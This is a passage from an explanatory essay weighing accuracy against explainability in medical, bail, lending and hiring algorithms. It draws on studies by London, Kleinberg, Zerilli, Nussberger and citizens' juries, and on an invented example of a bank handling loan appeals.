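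Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that tested results should count for more than a plausible story, and he applies this to software. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If a hospital rejects a more accurate program because it is opaque, some patients will go undiagnosed.

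London doesn't think a good test score is enough reason for hospitals to trust a program. He wants regulators to approve each program for one specific task, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, after a trial against existing care. Hospitals would then keep checking it. He discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated asthma patients' risk as lower than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If doctors had used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care, some of these patients would have died. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a model that let them see how much asthma counted and correct it. London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for anything else.

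That reply is fair, but someone had to notice the pattern first. Hospitals used Impact Pro for years without noticing that it predicted cost instead of need. A trial might have exposed the asthma problem too, but only after doctors had kept some patients out of intensive care.

Defenders of interpretable medical AI add that a program should be judged by how accurate the doctor is when she uses it. A doctor who can see the program's reasons may know when to ignore it, so her patients might do better with a slightly less accurate program if it shows its reasons. But explanations can also make busy people more willing to accept bad advice, so a hospital would have to test the doctor and program together to find out which effect is larger.

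### The bail study

London's argument matters most where software is more accurate than the alternative. An influential early attempt to show greater accuracy involved bail. Millions of times a year, American judges decide whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, based on what they expect the defendant to do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program to make the same prediction.

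Comparing the program with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got round part of this problem because chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and had the program pick more of them to jail, until as many were jailed as under a strict judge. They then compared crime among the people still free with crime among the defendants the strict judge had released.

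In one simulation, the program could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges often treat irrelevant details as informative.

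No court had let this program make its decisions, and in the later studies of real courts, algorithms did better than most judges in one place and worse in another. So a court can't assume that its own software is better than its judges just because a program did well in a simulation elsewhere.

The study also compared its program with judges rather than with another program that people can understand. A short checklist might have beaten the judges too. The results are a good reason to worry about keeping inaccurate judges, but they don't show how much accuracy a court would lose by insisting on a program it could explain.

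### Do people hold AI to a stricter standard?

The judges in the bail study were not easy to understand either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics expect more transparency from AI than people can offer. A loan officer may decide within seconds because she likes how an applicant is dressed, then sincerely cite his finances as the reason. Judges give reasons for their rulings, but appeal courts rarely re-examine a judge's impression of whether a witness was honest.

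When people explain an action, they usually mention beliefs and desires. They might say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing what her neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the *intentional stance*. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations at a similar level should be enough for software. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. They disagree with a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions.

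Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a stricter standard for AI in 2022. Their first example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The plane's stabilising software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply leaves out the design fault that made one broken sensor so dangerous. Their second example is a network that recognises dogs in photographs by doing complicated arithmetic on the colours of a few pixels. No ordinary belief corresponds to that arithmetic, so an explanation in everyday terms would be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful.

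The crash shows that investigators need to know how software works, but not that a driver needs the same information about her insurance. The network is a more serious problem for Zerilli and colleagues, because an explanation that nobody can check isn't worth much. But the insurer can test the explanation about driving at night by changing that one figure, without attributing any beliefs to the program.

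Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument of Zerilli and colleagues and sets it out in two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If loan officers hide their reasons and a bank could buy a program that shows its reasons, the officers' secrecy is no argument against buying it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can choose a program's design but nobody can redesign a judge's brain, so people have more responsibility for how a program works. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is desirable, so much of the dispute is about how much accuracy to give up for it.

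The double standard may also have a psychological cause. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people are less troubled by unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

### What people choose

People give predictable answers when asked only whether explanations matter. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that people could explain an AI system's decisions, even if the system was accurate. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs.

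The researchers then asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability. A group of 112 people, and later a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the opposite. On average people leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. These same conditions had made explanations seem more important when people didn't have to give up accuracy to get them.

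The lean was modest, with the average only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions must have varied widely. In the larger study, the stakes made very little difference. The choice on the slider was also odd, since no bank would consider a program that was "not at all accurate". The researchers acknowledge that they had defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

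Citizens' juries give people longer to think. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two British juries of 18 people each. The juries met for five days in 2019, heard from experts and voted on four uses of AI. For each use, jurors could choose one of three systems: one less accurate than a human expert but fully explained, one as accurate as an expert and partly explained, or one more accurate than an expert but unexplained.

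| Decision | Less accurate, fully explained | As accurate, partly explained | More accurate, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors had sensible reasons for treating these cases differently. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came out in. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was always one best candidate for an accurate system to find, and rejected applicants could use an explanation to improve their chances next time. They also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine.

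Stakes alone can't explain these votes, because a decision about an offender can change his life as much as a transplant changes a patient's. Whether the person and the institution want the same result seems to matter more. A patient and her hospital both want a kidney that her body will accept. An offender may dispute what the system is trying to predict, and to do that he needs to know how it treats him. None of the five uses in Nussberger and colleagues' slider studies involved criminal justice, so the juries' votes on it don't contradict those findings.

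The juries had only 36 members, and the evidence they heard may have influenced them. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, who had an obvious interest in accuracy, while the witnesses on recruitment and justice were potential users of the systems rather than people the systems would judge. The ICO (2019), the British data protection regulator, which helped fund the juries, acknowledged that the emphasis on accuracy may have led jurors to trust the systems too much and overlook the uses of an explanation. This research and the work by Nussberger and colleagues both predate the general use of chatbots, so people might choose differently now.

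According to HERC, a health research centre in Manchester, most jurors also thought that organisations generally need not explain an automated decision where people would not usually explain theirs. This is close to the single standard that Zerilli and colleagues want. But an industry that has never explained its decisions could use that history to avoid explaining its software. The standard would still help Lucie if she were American, because American lenders already had to give reasons.

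### An invented example with appeals

Juries and surveys treat a system's accuracy as fixed, but people can correct some errors afterwards, and an explanation may help them do so. Suppose a bank tests two models on the same applicants, one opaque and one that people can understand.

| | Opaque model | Legible model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants wrongly refused | 500 | 700 |
| Share of these refusals that appeals correct | 10% | 60% |
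| Wrongful refusals left after appeals | 450 | 280 |

The legible model starts with 200 more wrongful refusals and ends with 170 fewer. If *a* is the share that appeals correct under the legible model, it does better whenever

700 × (1 − *a*) < 450

which means that *a* must be more than 1 − 450/700, or about 36 per cent.

This is harder to achieve than it looks, because the share of errors that appeals correct depends on both how many wrongly refused people appeal and how often they win. If 75 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of those succeed, appeals correct 60 per cent of the errors. Even if 97 per cent of appeals succeeded, as they did against naviHealth's refusals, about 37 per cent of wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal before the legible model left fewer errors than the opaque one. If only 0.2 per cent appealed, as a lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth's patients do, and all of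 them won, the legible model would leave about 699 errors and the opaque one 499. A bank that makes appeals difficult therefore cannot defend a less accurate model by pointing to the model's explanations.

The bank could also improve appeals against the opaque model by having a loan officer judge each disputed file afresh, without seeing the score or needing to know how the model worked. If this corrected 44 per cent of the opaque model's errors, it would also leave 280 errors. So the example favours the legible model only if explanations make appeals succeed where a careful second look would not.

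The totals also don't show who is left with an error. People with little time, money or confidence are less likely to appeal, so the remaining 280 may be the applicants a refusal harms most. The 420 whose appeals succeed may still lose the house, because someone else could buy it before the appeal is decided.

The example also leaves out wrongful approvals, which nobody appeals. If the legible model approved more than 170 extra people who could not repay, it would leave more errors in total. Wrongful approvals may also be worse than wrongful denials, since someone who defaults on a mortgage can lose her home.

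Finally, the count leaves out the value of receiving an answer for its own sake. The bank may be right to refuse most of the people it refuses, and they get reasons under the legible model too. If appeals corrected only 30 per cent of the legible model's errors, 490 wrongful refusals would remain, 40 more than under the opaque model. If the bank refused 5,000 people, that would be one more wrongful refusal for every 125 people who received reasons. That trade-off seems defensible for a mortgage lender, particularly if the reasons help people to qualify later. It would be much harder to defend in a cancer clinic, where the 40 extra errors could be missed tumours.

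### Does the bank have to choose?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead use models that are understandable from the start. She thinks simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as someone's age or number of missed payments. Van der Veer and colleagues note that some health care decisions don't need a complex model, so using a simple one gives up no accuracy.

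Rudin's claim is less convincing for photographs and scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Lucie's file falls in between. Her late payments are meaningful facts, but a list of everyone she follows online is more like a photograph, and a model might find patterns in it that no short list of rules could capture. The bank could find out whether ignoring such data would reduce accuracy by having a competent team build the best legible model they can and comparing it with SmartCredit on the same past loans. Until a bank has made this comparison, it doesn't know whether it would have to give up any accuracy to make decisions people can understand.

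Organisations also have a motive to exaggerate how complicated their software is. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators got Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

If the opaque model proves more accurate, the bank could still use both models. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest running a simpler model alongside a complex one and showing people both results. The bank could go further and refuse an applicant only when both models rejected her, and then give her the legible model's reasons. Those reasons would be genuine, because she would have got the loan if the legible model had approved her. The bank would wrongly refuse fewer people than with either model alone, but it would also lend to more people who could not repay.

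Legible models have limits too. London points out that even simple kinds of model become impossible to follow when they contain enough factors, and that a factor can predict an outcome without causing it. If people with many credit cards tend to default, Lucie could raise her score by closing two of hers without becoming more likely to repay. But with a legible model, if following fans of French film lowered her score, the bank could at least see it. It could remove that factor, measure how much worse the predictions became, and decide whether the loss was small enough to accept.
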